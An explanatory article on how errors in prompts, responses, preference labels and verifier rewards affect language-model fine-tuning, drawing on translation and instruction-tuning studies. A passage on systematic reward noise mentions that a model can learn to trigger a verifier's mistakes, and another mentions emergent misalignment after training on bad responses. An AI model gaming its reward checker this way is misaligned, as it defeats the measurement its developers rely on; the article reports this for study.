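# Noise in prompts, responses, preference labels and rewards: how much fine-tuning tolerates

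## The parts of a training pair and the ways each can be wrong

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples that give it a particular behaviour, such as answering questions or declining dangerous requests. Each fine-tuning example is a training pair, which consists of a prompt (the text the model receives) and a signal about what a good output would be.

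People write some of these examples and other models write many more. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that for teaching models to follow instructions, large machine-written datasets now work best on most tasks. Both people and models make mistakes, which are usually called noise, and the noise rate is the share of examples, labels or rewards that are wrong. Some models are unharmed by far more noise than it takes to ruin others. The difference may come from where the mistake is, in the prompt or in the signal, or from what kind of mistake it is. Experiments often vary both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

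### Three ways to fine-tune

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The answer is Canberra, though plenty of people would guess Sydney, which is larger.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies a question and a response, and training makes the model more likely to give that response to that question.

In preference training, each prompt comes with two responses and a preference label, which records the one a judge found better. One way to use the labels is to train a reward model, a language model converted to output a single score. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the labels, and reinforcement learning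 then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the labels without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no stored response. The model writes several answers to the question, and a checker called the verifier gives each one a reward, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The verifier usually compares the final answer with a stored reference answer in mathematics, and it runs tests for code.

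| Method | Prompt side | Target side |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | What is the capital of Australia? | The response "The capital of Australia is Canberra." |
| Preference training | What is the capital of Australia? | Two responses, one naming Canberra and one naming Sydney, and a label that marks Canberra as better |
| RLVR | What is the capital of Australia? | The reference answer "Canberra", from which a verifier works out a reward for whatever the model writes |

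### What the model learns to write, and what it only reads

Training works by pushing down a number called the loss. For SFT, with a prompt x and a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L(x, y) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the next response token, given the prompt and the response so far. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) gives the same sum, divided by the number of response tokens, as the conventional objective. No term covers the prompt tokens. Practitioners call this prompt masking, and Lambert describes it as normal in SFT and the other post-training methods.

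Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and when the model reaches the city's name in the response, it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05. If the stored response has "Canberra", that token adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss. If it has "Sydney", the token adds about 3.0, and training can reduce that only by making "Sydney" more likely after this question. If the mistake is in the prompt instead, with "capital" misspelled as "captial", the model isn't trained to write the misspelling, because the loss covers only the response tokens. It learns only to produce "Canberra" after reading "captial".

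Under SFT, a model conditions on a noisy prompt but learns to reproduce a noisy response, which is the best argument for expecting noise in prompts to do less harm. But masking the prompt out of the loss is a convention, and some researchers, including Chatterjee and colleagues, have trained models with part of the loss on the prompt. More importantly, the prompt x still appears in every term of the loss. Masking keeps the model from learning to write bad prompts, but it doesn't stop the model from learning the wrong answer to a good prompt.

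### Kinds of noise

Surface noise is damage to the wording of a prompt that leaves the paired response a good answer. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) produced it in six ways: they deleted stop words (words like "the" and "of"), shuffled words, deleted words at random, replaced words, inserted words and added misspellings. One of their misspelt instructions, "Rewrite the givdn paragraphu in a shorter, easier to understand frm", is still easy to understand. But some of these edits can change what a prompt asks for, so that the response no longer fits. If the word deleted from "Translate the sentence into French" is "French", a French translation is no longer an obvious answer. Alajrami and colleagues acknowledge that some of their replacements may alter the core meaning.

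In a mismatched pair, the prompt and the response are each sound but do not belong together, as when the question about Australia is followed by "Simmer the lentils for 25 minutes." A wrong response, such as "Sydney", addresses the prompt but is false, poor or harmful.

In preference data, the typical error is a flipped label, which marks Sydney as a better response than Canberra. In RLVR, the typical error is a wrong reward. It is a false positive if an incorrect response is rewarded and a false negative if a correct one is not. For example, a verifier that rejects "Canberra, ACT" because of its format gives a false negative. If the reference answer is wrongly "Sydney", the verifier makes both errors, because it rewards Sydney and rejects Canberra.

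Any of these errors can be random or systematic. The distinction comes from the study of classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, separated errors that are equally likely for every example, those that are more likely for some classes than others, and those that depend on the input itself, as when annotators mislabel examples near the border between two classes. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, define the last kind as errors whose probability depends on the example's features as well as its true label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses the same three categories.

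*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to rewards. It treats noise as random if, given whether the output is correct, the noise is independent of the prompt and the output. The errors of a verifier that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones still count as random, provided that chance alone decides which answers it misjudges. A systematic error depends on something in the text. An annotator who accidentally mislabels one comparison in ten produces random noise, while one who prefers the longer response whenever the two are close may be wrong just as often, but a model can learn from those labels that longer responses are rewarded.

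Egashira and colleagues point out that under random noise, a verifier's rates of false positives and false negatives stay constant through training. Under systematic error, these rates can change because the model can learn to trigger the verifier's mistakes or avoid them. A noise rate estimated from a spot check before training may therefore no longer hold by the end.

SFT data can have a similar problem. Suppose a fifth of the capital-city questions in a dataset have wrong answers. If the wrong answers are arbitrary cities, a model can learn little from them beyond the individual errors. If they always name the country's largest city, a model can learn that rule, and it will then answer Toronto for Canada and Istanbul for Turkey even if neither country appeared in the data.

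### Why a mismatch has no side

Surface noise is in the prompt and a wrong answer is in the response, but a mismatch is in the pairing of the two. Shuffling the prompts is therefore the same as shuffling the responses, and neither does more harm.

Randomly shuffling the prompts in a training set has the same effect as randomly shuffling the responses. For example, suppose prompts A, B and C are paired with responses a, b and c. Moving every response down one row, with the last going to the top, gives A–c, B–a and C–b. Moving every prompt up one row, with the first going to the bottom, gives the same three pairs in a different order, and the order of a training set carries no meaning. In general, any rearrangement of the responses produces the same set of pairs as the inverse rearrangement of the prompts. A random shuffle of either column gives each possible set the same probability. The same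 is true when only a fifth of the pairs are shuffled.

In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) specify whether they scrambled the word order of the source sentence or of its translation. For misaligned sentences, they say only that they shuffled "one side" of the corpus, which is enough detail because shuffling either side mismatches the pairs.

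The equivalence depends on the replacements coming from inside the dataset. A pure shuffle keeps the same prompts and responses and changes only how they are paired. If a developer brings in new responses from elsewhere, the prompts stay the same but the overall mix of responses changes, so it makes sense to call the responses the faulty part.

If the shuffle destroyed every link between prompt and response, a model could learn at most what responses look like in general. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much that alone achieves by fine-tuning two small models on about a thousand good responses, with each prompt replaced by an empty string. In head-to-head comparisons with a normally tuned Llama-2-7B, a judge model preferred their version 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned model won 2.4% of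 the time. They explain the result by arguing that pretraining had already taught the link, since the untuned model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than another instruction's response in 80.4% of comparisons. A model trained on shuffled pairs would probably win less often than 43%. An empty prompt doesn't contradict anything the model knows, but a mismatched pair, such as a question about Australia followed by a lentil recipe, is evidence that prompts do not matter.

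### One hundred copies of one question

A small calculation shows how these kinds of noise differ even at the same rate. Suppose a dataset contains the question about Australia 100 times, with 20 faulty copies, and an ideal learner trains on it until the SFT loss reaches its minimum. If the same prompt is followed by 80 responses of one sort and 20 of another, the loss is −80 log q − 20 log(1 − q), where q is the probability the learner assigns to the first sort. The loss is lowest when 80/q = 20/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8. The learner therefore reproduces the proportions it saw after each prompt.

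| Fault in 20 of the 100 copies | What follows the clean question in the data | Ideal learner's answer to the clean question |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled wording | Canberra, 80 times out of 80 | Canberra, 100% |
| Response from another question | Canberra 80 times, unrelated text 20 times | Canberra 80%, unrelated text 20% |
| Wrong answer | Canberra 80 times, Sydney 20 times | Canberra 80%, Sydney 20% |

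The garbled copies do no harm, and they also teach the learner to answer "Canberra" to garbled versions of the question. When answers are sampled, the other two faults each spoil one answer in five. If the developer always takes the most likely answer instead, the output is "Canberra" in all three cases, so a test run that way would not reveal the damage.

The mismatch row also leaves out some of the harm. If the 20 stray responses came from swapping responses within the dataset, 20 copies of "Canberra" were paired with other prompts. A question about lentils that appears once may now have "Canberra" as its only response, and the ideal learner will always answer it that way.

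The result for garbled prompts assumes that the learner does not confuse them with clean ones. Confusing a garbled prompt with the clean version of the same question would do no harm, since both are paired with the right answer. But a garbled prompt can also look like a different question. If "Australia" loses two letters and becomes "Austria", the pair teaches that the capital of Austria is Canberra, and the typing error has become a mismatch. Heavier garbling makes this more likely, and a completely illegible prompt gives no clue to which response should follow.

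A real model may not match the ideal learner. Song and colleagues cite evidence that deep networks can fit an entire training set at any proportion of corrupted labels, so a model trained for long enough can approach the 80/20 split. Fine-tuning is often much shorter. Alajrami and colleagues, for example, made only one pass over their data. A model that learned about Canberra in pretraining may well still answer correctly more than 80% of the time.

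A model trained on preference labels or rewards does not reproduce errors in proportion to their frequency, as it does in SFT. If 20 of 100 labels are flipped at random, the best-fitting reward model still scores Canberra above Sydney, though by a narrower margin, and reinforcement learning trains the model toward the higher-scoring answer. The noise can therefore largely disappear from the output, as long as it is random and affects fewer than half of the labels.

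### Why 25% on one side is not 25% on the other

Song and colleagues report the view, from older research on classifiers, that noise in labels harms accuracy more than noise in inputs does. Frénay and Verleysen give two reasons: an example has many features but only one label, and features vary in importance whereas the label always matters a great deal. Part of this carries over to language models, since a prompt has many words and most of them are dispensable. But a response, unlike a single label, may run to hundreds of tokens and contain just one wrong date.

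Any such ranking also needs a common unit, and there isn't one. Alajrami and colleagues varied the share of instructions they disturbed from none to all, and five of their six operations changed about a quarter of the words in a disturbed instruction. When they disturbed 25% of instructions, those operations changed only about one instruction word in sixteen, and the text that accompanied the instructions stayed the same. In a dataset with 25% wrong answers, a quarter of the responses the model learns to produce are wrong, so the two 25% figures aren't comparable.

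A fairer measure of noise might be the share of pairs in which the response is no longer a good answer to the prompt as it now stands. If 25% of the answers are wrong, that share is 25%. If every instruction is lightly misspelt, it could be close to zero. This measure still counts a clumsy answer and a dangerous one equally.

When errors are spread evenly over the wrong values, a label with c possible values stops carrying information at a noise rate of (c − 1)/c, so labels with fewer values tolerate less noise. The limit is 90% for a label with ten values but 50% for a preference label, which has two. Flipping 40% of preference labels is therefore four fifths of the way to the limit. Free-text responses have no such fixed limit. If half of the responses to a question are wrong, but each in a different way, the right one is still by far the most common.

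### What "tolerates" can mean

The outcome needs to be specified as carefully as the input. The most common measure is benchmark accuracy, the share of standard test questions that the model answers correctly after noisy training. Robustness is whether the model still answers correctly when the question itself is garbled. Alajrami and colleagues measured both. Truthfulness can differ from either, since a model may pick Canberra as Australia's capital from four options and still assert something false when it writes freely. Harmful behaviour is another outcome, and it may appear on prompts unrelated to the faulty examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it follows fine-tuning on narrowly bad responses, and a geography or arithmetic test would not reveal it.

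How harmful an error seems also depends on what the model is compared with and when it is measured. The models that Hewitt and colleagues trained without prompts are much better than the untuned model but somewhat worse than models fine-tuned normally. Egashira and colleagues class some training runs as delayed because the model ends up about where clean rewards would have taken it but needs more steps to get there. Lambert observes that models can recover from some noise in their SFT data when further training stages follow, but a developer who stops after SFT doesn't get this benefit.

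## Machine translation: the same noise placed on the source side and on the target side

In machine translation, the prompt is a sentence in one language (the source) and the response is its translation into another (the target). Both are ordinary text of similar length, so researchers can put the same corruption on either side and compare the damage. Few other tasks allow this comparison; a flipped preference label, for instance, has no equivalent in a prompt.

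Translation researchers mostly report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences the output shares with a human translation.

### Shuffled, foreign and copied sentences

Khayrallah and Koehn made the most complete comparison in 2018. They trained recurrent neural networks from scratch to translate German into English, with no pretraining on general text. Training on the clean corpus alone, about 83 million tokens in each language, gave a BLEU score of 27.2. They then kept every clean pair and added faulty pairs equal to between 5% and 100% of the clean corpus, so at the 100% setting half of the training pairs were faulty.

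| Fault | Source side, 5% added | Target side, 5% added | Source side, 100% added | Target side, 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | −0.3 | −0.2 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Wrong language (French) | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Untranslated copy | 0.0 | −9.6 | −0.3 | −24.0 |

Shuffling words did slightly more harm on the source side than on the target side at 100% noise, but the gap may mean little because the scores don't fall steadily as noise increases. Shuffling source words lowered the score by 0.8 points at 20% noise but only 0.6 at 50%. These results suggest that shuffling did no more harm on the target side than on the source side.

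French did more harm on the target side than on the source side. Still, a model trained on equal amounts of German–French and German–English text translated only 6.7% of the test sentences into French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute the low rate to subject matter, since the French pairs came from a different collection and the test sentences resembled the clean corpus. French targets on the same subjects as the test sentences might have done much more harm.

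Untranslated target sentences, shown in the last row of the table, did far more damage than any other noise in the table. Khayrallah and Koehn created these pairs by putting the German sentence on both sides. Adding 5% of such pairs cut the score from 27.2 to 17.6. Adding 20% cut it to 5.6, and 60% of the model's outputs were exact copies of the German input. Untranslated source sentences, where the English sentence was on both sides, barely lowered the score.

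### Why a few copies do so much damage

Part of the difference between the two kinds of copy arises because every test input is German. German–German pairs teach a model to copy the kind of sentence it will be tested on, whereas English–English pairs can teach it to copy English, which the test inputs don't contain.

That can't be the whole explanation, because shuffled targets also follow clean German sentences in the training data, and they lowered the score by only 1.1 points. Mismatched pairs, whose noise belongs to neither side, also have clean German sources, and they lowered it by 1.9 points at the 100% setting. Copying differs from both because it is a very easy rule to learn. Once the first word of the output is German, the source sentence determines all the others.

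A rough calculation shows how a rare fault can then take over. Translation systems commonly use beam search, which keeps several partial outputs in play and looks for the complete one with the highest probability. Suppose the best English translation of a sentence has 20 tokens. Other wordings would also be acceptable, so the model gives each token an average probability of 0.8. When the added copies equal 5% of the clean corpus, they make up one training pair in 21. The probabilities of three possible outputs are then roughly as follows:

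- The best translation: (20/21) × 0.8²⁰, or about 0.011.
- A copy of the source: 1/21, or about 0.048, since nothing after the first word is in doubt.
- One particular scrambled order of 20 different words, even if half of the training targets were scrambled: 0.5/20!, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The copy is about four times as likely as the best translation, although copies make up less than 5% of the data. No scrambled sentence comes close, because scrambling spreads its probability over a very large number of possible word orders. In the example of Australia's capital, always taking the most likely answer hid the fault because there was only one right answer and it was short. In translation, the probability of a correct answer is split among many possible sentences, while the probability of copying all goes to one.

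Results from real systems are messier but fit this pattern. Khayrallah and Koehn cite work by Myle Ott and colleagues in which copies made up under 2% of the training data but were over-represented in beam search output, and wider searches were affected more. In Khayrallah and Koehn's own copying experiments, scores on held-out text rose and then fell during training, so the models had begun to translate before they switched to copying.

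Ordinary web data also contains German text on the target side. When Khayrallah and Koehn doubled their corpus with raw text from a web crawl, the score fell by 9.9 points. They inspected 200 of the crawled pairs by hand and found that 41% were misaligned, 10% had German on both sides and 4% were untranslated. Misalignment alone lowered the score very little, so the German on the target side probably caused most of the drop.

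### Llama-2 trained on machine-translated text

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, found that 32 sentence pairs were enough to make Llama-2 7B, a pretrained language model, translate at least as well as three general-purpose chat models. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly shows the model which task to perform and adds little skill. If so, bad pairs might matter less, because the model can already translate, or more, because a few dozen examples determine how it behaves.

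To find out, they trained Llama-2 on 32 or 1,024 pairs of genuine English and machine-translated text. The translated text was in German, which the model knows well, or Hausa, which it had barely seen in pretraining. A program translated either whole sentences or, more crudely, word by word. The faulty German was the target in English-to-German training and the source in German-to-English training.

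The main measure was COMET, a trained model that rates a translation against the original and a human reference. Faulty German targets clearly lowered COMET scores, and the word-by-word version lowered them more than the sentence version. The model had learned to translate literally. Asked to put a German complaint into English, it wrote "The find I honestly said very annoying." A model trained on clean pairs wrote "I find that really annoying." The faulty training pairs all ran from English into German, so the literal translation had carried over to a direction the model hadn't been trained on. The same happened with Chinese.

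Faulty Hausa targets did less harm, especially when the model translated out of English. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 is too weak in Hausa to reproduce the faults, so it learns the task without them. The noise was on the target side in both cases, and the difference in harm came from the model's familiarity with the language.

Measured by COMET, noise on the source side did much less damage than noise on the target side. In translation out of English, models trained on noisy sources often beat those trained on clean ones, but the clean-trained models were already failing at this task. Training only on pairs with English as the target impairs translation into other languages even when the data is clean, and Zhu and colleagues saw such models copy the source sentence. Noise in the source seems to have reduced this copying.

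In an appendix on the BLEU scores for the same experiments, Zhu and colleagues write that degradation is "more noticeable when injecting noise into the source translation side". This contradicts their abstract and their main discussion, where they report that target-side noise does more harm and that noisy sources sometimes improved BLEU as well as COMET. They give the scores only in charts and don't explain the conflict. The appendix sentence may be a writing error, or BLEU and COMET may give different results.

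*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that COMET can score output in entirely the wrong language far above an empty output or random sentences in the right language, and recommends checking it against an overlap measure such as BLEU. A model that echoes English when asked for Czech could therefore score too high on COMET. The finding that target noise is more harmful than source noise is best read as a COMET result for a language the model knows well.

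The design also can't separate the effect of which side is noisy from the effect of which language the model learns to produce. The English was always clean, so moving the noise from target to source also reversed the direction of training. One model learned to write machine-made German, and the other learned to write human English. The comparison is still useful to a developer who has a lot of bad German.

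### When noisy sources did harm

In *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, He, Gu and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which source noise did considerable harm. A network trained from scratch on 100,000 clean English–German pairs scored 15.6 BLEU. In one variant, they first trained the network on sources with words randomly dropped, masked and shuffled, each paired with its genuine German translation, and then on the clean pairs.

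The model scored 6.7 after the first stage. The second stage, 100,000 updates on clean data, raised the score to 11.3, which was still 4.3 points below the model trained without the noise.

Replacing the human translations with a model's own removed the problem. With the same noisy sources, the score was 10.4 after the first stage and 16.0 after the second, slightly above the baseline. He et al. suggest that a model's translations are easier to fit because they are simpler and more regular than a person's. With only 100,000 pairs, a network already has trouble fitting human translations from clean sources. Noisy sources make this harder, and the first stage then leaves the network at a bad starting point for the second.

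They offer this as an intuition and did not test it separately, but missing information looks like a weak alternative explanation. Deleting source words leaves parts of the target with nothing to correspond to, which could teach a model to invent content. However, the model-written targets were also translations of the undamaged sentences, so they had the same gaps, and those gaps alone can't account for a difference of almost five points.

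The same paper has a case where faulty targets did no harm. He and colleagues had their 15.6-point model translate about 3.8 million more English sentences, then trained a new model on those translations alone. It scored 16.8, and 17.9 after training on the clean pairs. The targets must have contained many mistakes, yet the new model outscored the one that produced them. He and colleagues credit most of the gain to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so pushes it to give similar inputs similar outputs. When they also damaged the source sentences, the final score rose to 19.3. In these experiments, the same kind of source noise helped or hurt depending on the target paired with it.

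### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) comes closest to repeating the 2018 comparison, this time with pretrained language models. Its translation experiments used 20,000 English–French pairs. The source-side noise was typos in about 10% of the words, and the target-side noise was an unrelated French sentence in place of the translation.

| Model | Clean data | Typos in 40% of sources | Unrelated targets in 40% of pairs |
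|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.08 | 4.79 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 44.80 | 44.48 | 42.68 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.95 | 52.04 | 50.37 |

The paper concludes that faults in the target do the most damage, as they did here for all three models. But replacing a translation with an unrelated sentence creates a mismatched pair, so the experiment compares mismatches with surface noise and provides little evidence about whether the side matters. The small size of the loss is more surprising. Llama-2 lost only 1.6 points with 40% of its targets wrong, much as the recurrent network of 2018 lost 1.9 with half of its pairs misaligned. Unrelated sentences, like scrambled ones, give a model no rule to learn. Gaps of a point or so also deserve caution, because when the researchers repeated a sentiment-classification run with 40% flipped labels, Llama-2's accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 95.7% depending on the random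 seed.

Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues came closer to placing identical text on both sides in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026). To build a translator for Romansh, a Swiss minority language with six written varieties, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate German text into Romansh and added the results to genuine translation pairs. They then fine-tuned NLLB, a pretrained translation model, in both directions at once. The machine-written Romansh was therefore the target when the model learned German-to-Romansh and the source when it learned the reverse.

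When used as the target, the text lowered the average score from 29.2 BLEU to 26.8 or 26.6, depending on the starting German texts. When the same text was used as the source, the average COMET score rose from 82.0 to 89.9 or 91.4. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared because BLEU and COMET are different measures.

The reason is that Gemini tends to drift into the better-documented varieties. When Vamvas and colleagues ran a language classifier on the text Gemini had produced as Sutsilvan, the smallest variety, it recognised only 17% as Sutsilvan. Even though they relabelled the text to match before training, the score for translation into Sutsilvan fell from 29.2 to 12.4 with one set of German texts, while the score for the most widely documented variety rose. A sentence in the wrong variety is a bad target to learn from, but it still carries the meaning, so it can serve well enough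 as a source.

The opposite arrangement, with authentic Romansh and machine-written German, did better in both directions, at 42.5 BLEU into Romansh and 92.4 COMET into German. For translation into German, the machine-written text was the target, yet the model still beat those trained on authentic German targets and machine-written Romansh sources. Gemini writes good German but unreliable Romansh, and that difference mattered more than whether its text was the source or the target.

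Targets can also be unnaturally literal without being wrong. For *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to examine samples from a widely used fine-tuning set. In 40.4% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34.2% of the German–English pairs, more than a fifth of the translation was unnaturally literal. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B produced more natural translations when GPT-4 had polished the targets before fine-tuning. Translators ranked the English–Chinese output of three Llama versions, with 1 as the best rank. The version trained on polished targets averaged 1.4, and the version trained on the original targets averaged 2.3. Li and colleagues did not vary the source side, but their result agrees with Llama-2's tendency to translate literally after fine-tuning on word-by-word targets.

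Studies of naturally noisy data, which don't separate source noise from target noise, give mixed results. In *ReMova* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 32.54 BLEU on conversation with three examples in the prompt, 31.61 after fine-tuning on uncleaned English–Belarusian pairs, and 34.74 after fine-tuning on cleaned pairs. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), filtering the pairs improved translation from English into Chinese and, slightly, into Indonesian, but didn't help in the reverse directions. The mix of noise types may explain the difference, since an overall noise rate doesn't distinguish copied targets from misaligned ones.

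### From translations to open-ended responses

The lesson about predictable faults should also apply to ordinary instruction data. There, the equivalents of the copied sentence are responses that repeat the prompt, or a stock apology given to questions that should have been answered. Good answers to an open question vary far more than good translations of a sentence, so each one has an even smaller share of the probability, while the apology is a single string. A search for the most likely response would heavily favour the apology. Chat systems usually sample their responses instead, which should keep the apology about as common as it is in the data.

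The problem seen in Llama-2's literal translations from Chinese could also arise with instruction data. A model can apply a way of responding to prompts unlike any in its training set, so a developer who checks only the kinds of prompt that had bad responses may miss the damage.

The figures for source noise are harder to apply to instruction fine-tuning. A translation has to account for nearly every word of its source, so each deleted word does some damage, whereas most instructions contain words that can be removed without obscuring the request. The largest losses also came from networks trained from scratch, which had to learn from the noisy pairs what a pretrained model has already learned.

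BLEU is a poor guide to harm outside translation because it measures overlap with a reference. A response that names the wrong drug in an otherwise correct paragraph would score almost as high as one that names the right drug.

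## Fine-tuning on scrambled instructions

People often type requests with words missing or out of order, and readers can usually still understand them. Alajrami and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn from such requests. They combined three public datasets into 122,806 examples, each with an instruction, a response and often some input text for the instruction to act on. They made five versions of the data, damaging 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions. They divided the damage equally among six methods, including deleting words and adding misspellings, and left the input text and responses unchanged.

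They fine-tuned four pretrained models on each version: Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion. Instead of changing all of a model's weights, they trained a small set of added ones, a cheaper method called LoRA. They used five tests:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- BBH has 23 kinds of hard reasoning problem.
- GSM8K has arithmetic word problems at school level.
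- TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.
- ToxiGen has prompts that try to draw out hateful text about demographic groups.

On BBH and GSM8K, the models either reasoned step by step before answering or answered directly.

### Accuracy after training on damaged instructions

| Model and test | Untuned | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned with every instruction damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
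| Llama-70B, MMLU | 75.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| Qwen-7B, MMLU | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama-70B, GSM8K with reasoning | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama-70B, BBH with reasoning | 78.3 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen-7B, BBH direct | 31.0 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen-72B, BBH direct | 26.4 | 66.6 | 67.1 |

The Qwen-7B result on MMLU is weak evidence that the noise was harmless. All five tuned versions scored 74.3 or 74.4, and so did the untuned model. If the noise had erased some of the model's knowledge, the score would have dropped. But MMLU can't show whether the model learned less from noisy data than from clean data, because clean data didn't raise the score either.

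Direct answers on BBH are a much better test. Fine-tuning on clean instructions raised Qwen-72B's score by 40 points, and fine-tuning with every instruction damaged raised it by at least as much. The untuned model already scored 82.7 on the same problems when it reasoned before answering, so fine-tuning probably taught it more about presenting answers than finding them.

The small gains from noise are less convincing than the absence of any large loss, which recurs across four models and several tests. Llama-8B's scores on BBH with reasoning were 63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2 as the share of damaged instructions rose from none to all. Nothing about the noise explains that pattern, so a half-point gain like Llama-70B's on MMLU could easily be chance. The published standard deviations cover three runs, but they are also reported for the untuned models, so the runs seem to repeat the test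 and not the training.

Alajrami and colleagues hoped that noisy training would help models handle users' noisy instructions, so they also damaged the test instructions. Damaging all of them lowered Llama-70B's MMLU score by 6.7 points after clean training and by 5.8 after fully noisy training. The largest benefit was for Qwen-7B on BBH with reasoning. On damaged tests, it scored 54.9 without fine-tuning, 50.6 after clean training, and 54.8 after training with half of the instructions damaged. Clean fine-tuning seems to have made this model more dependent on tidy wording, and the noise prevented that. But when the model answered BBH directly, it scored slightly higher after clean training (43.2) than after fully noisy training (42.1).

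The scores on damaged GSM8K tests are best ignored. Qwen-7B scored about 13 when a quarter of the test instructions were damaged and about 45 when all of them were, though more damage can't make a test easier. These are roughly the scores one would get by counting correct answers only on the damaged questions.

### Shuffling every word

In the main experiment, shuffling moved only a quarter of an instruction's words. In a further experiment, Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama-8B on one of the three datasets, whose responses GPT-4 had written, and shuffled between 25% and 100% of the words in every training instruction. They tested the model on clean instructions.

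| Words shuffled | BBH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen (% toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 65.8 | 55.8 | 33.5 | 85.4 |
| None | 60.9 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 91.1 |
| 25% | 61.0 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 90.6 |
| 50% | 60.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| 75% | 62.4 | 56.5 | 58.9 | 90.0 |
| 100% | 62.3 | 58.0 | 61.3 | 90.2 |

TruthfulQA is the most useful column because fine-tuning nearly doubled the score, which is the share of answers that were both true and informative. Shuffling every word in the instructions did not reduce it. Changing the dataset had a far larger effect. After training with clean instructions on Dolly, a smaller dataset that people wrote by hand, the same model scored 32.8, a difference of 27 points. Dolly's prompts and responses both differ from those in the other dataset, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the change.

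Full shuffling also removes less information than it might seem to, because it keeps every word. Most readers could still guess that "Shorter form paragraph the rewrite understand given easier a in to" asks for a paragraph to be rewritten. Some instructions depend on word order. "Translate from French to English" and "Translate from English to French" contain the same words, so shuffling makes them indistinguishable. But if the input text is in French, the model can still tell which one was meant.

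### Is the noise a form of regularisation?

Alajrami and colleagues suggest that damaged instructions act as regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages a model from fitting its examples too closely. They cite a 1995 result by Chris Bishop about adding small random numbers to a network's inputs. Suppose a network f should predict y from a number x, and training adds noise with mean 0 and variance σ² to x. To a first approximation, the average squared error becomes

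(f(x) − y)² + σ² f′(x)²

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is large when a small change in x changes the prediction a lot, so training with noise favours networks whose output changes smoothly. By analogy, a model trained on many damaged versions of "summarise this paragraph", each followed by a good summary, should depend less on the exact wording.

The Qwen-7B result on damaged BBH tests fits this account, but other evidence is less favourable. Bishop's result concerns small numerical changes, and deleting a word such as "not" is a large change. The models also saw each example only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise it. The closest equivalent of Bishop's noise in language models is NEFTune, which adds random numbers to the vectors representing the input tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues note that NEFTune improved response quality but not scores on a standard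 set of benchmarks. If scrambled words work in the same way, accuracy tests are unlikely to show the benefit.

A simpler explanation for the lack of harm is that the models hardly needed the instructions. The input text was intact, and it often shows what the task is. For example, a model can tell from a passage followed by a question that it should answer the question. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the model may infer the task largely from the input. The beginning of the response also shows what the task is. After "Here is a shorter version", the model needs little from the instruction to predict the rest, so only the first few tokens depend heavily on the instruction.

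These explanations predict different results if the input text is also damaged. Regularisation should still help, up to a point, but a model that relied on the input should do worse. Alajrami and colleagues did not test this, but they published four answers that Llama-70B gave, after fully noisy training, to damaged versions of a question about the correct order of adjectives. It answered correctly when the instruction lacked stop words or had misspellings. It failed when "following" replaced "correct", and when the words "sentence" and "order" were missing. Four examples prove little, but they suggest that noisy training did not enable the model to recover missing information.

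### Removing the instruction altogether

If training barely needs instructions, deleting them should do limited harm. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on responses alone, and it came fairly close to a normally tuned model. OLMo-7B did about as well, winning 43.7% of comparisons with its normally tuned version, while the untuned model won 4.7%. OLMo is a useful check because its developers did not intentionally include instruction data in pretraining. Some training responses began by restating the request, which could have given the model the missing instruction. Slightly under 10% did so, and removing the restatements left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged at 43.3%.

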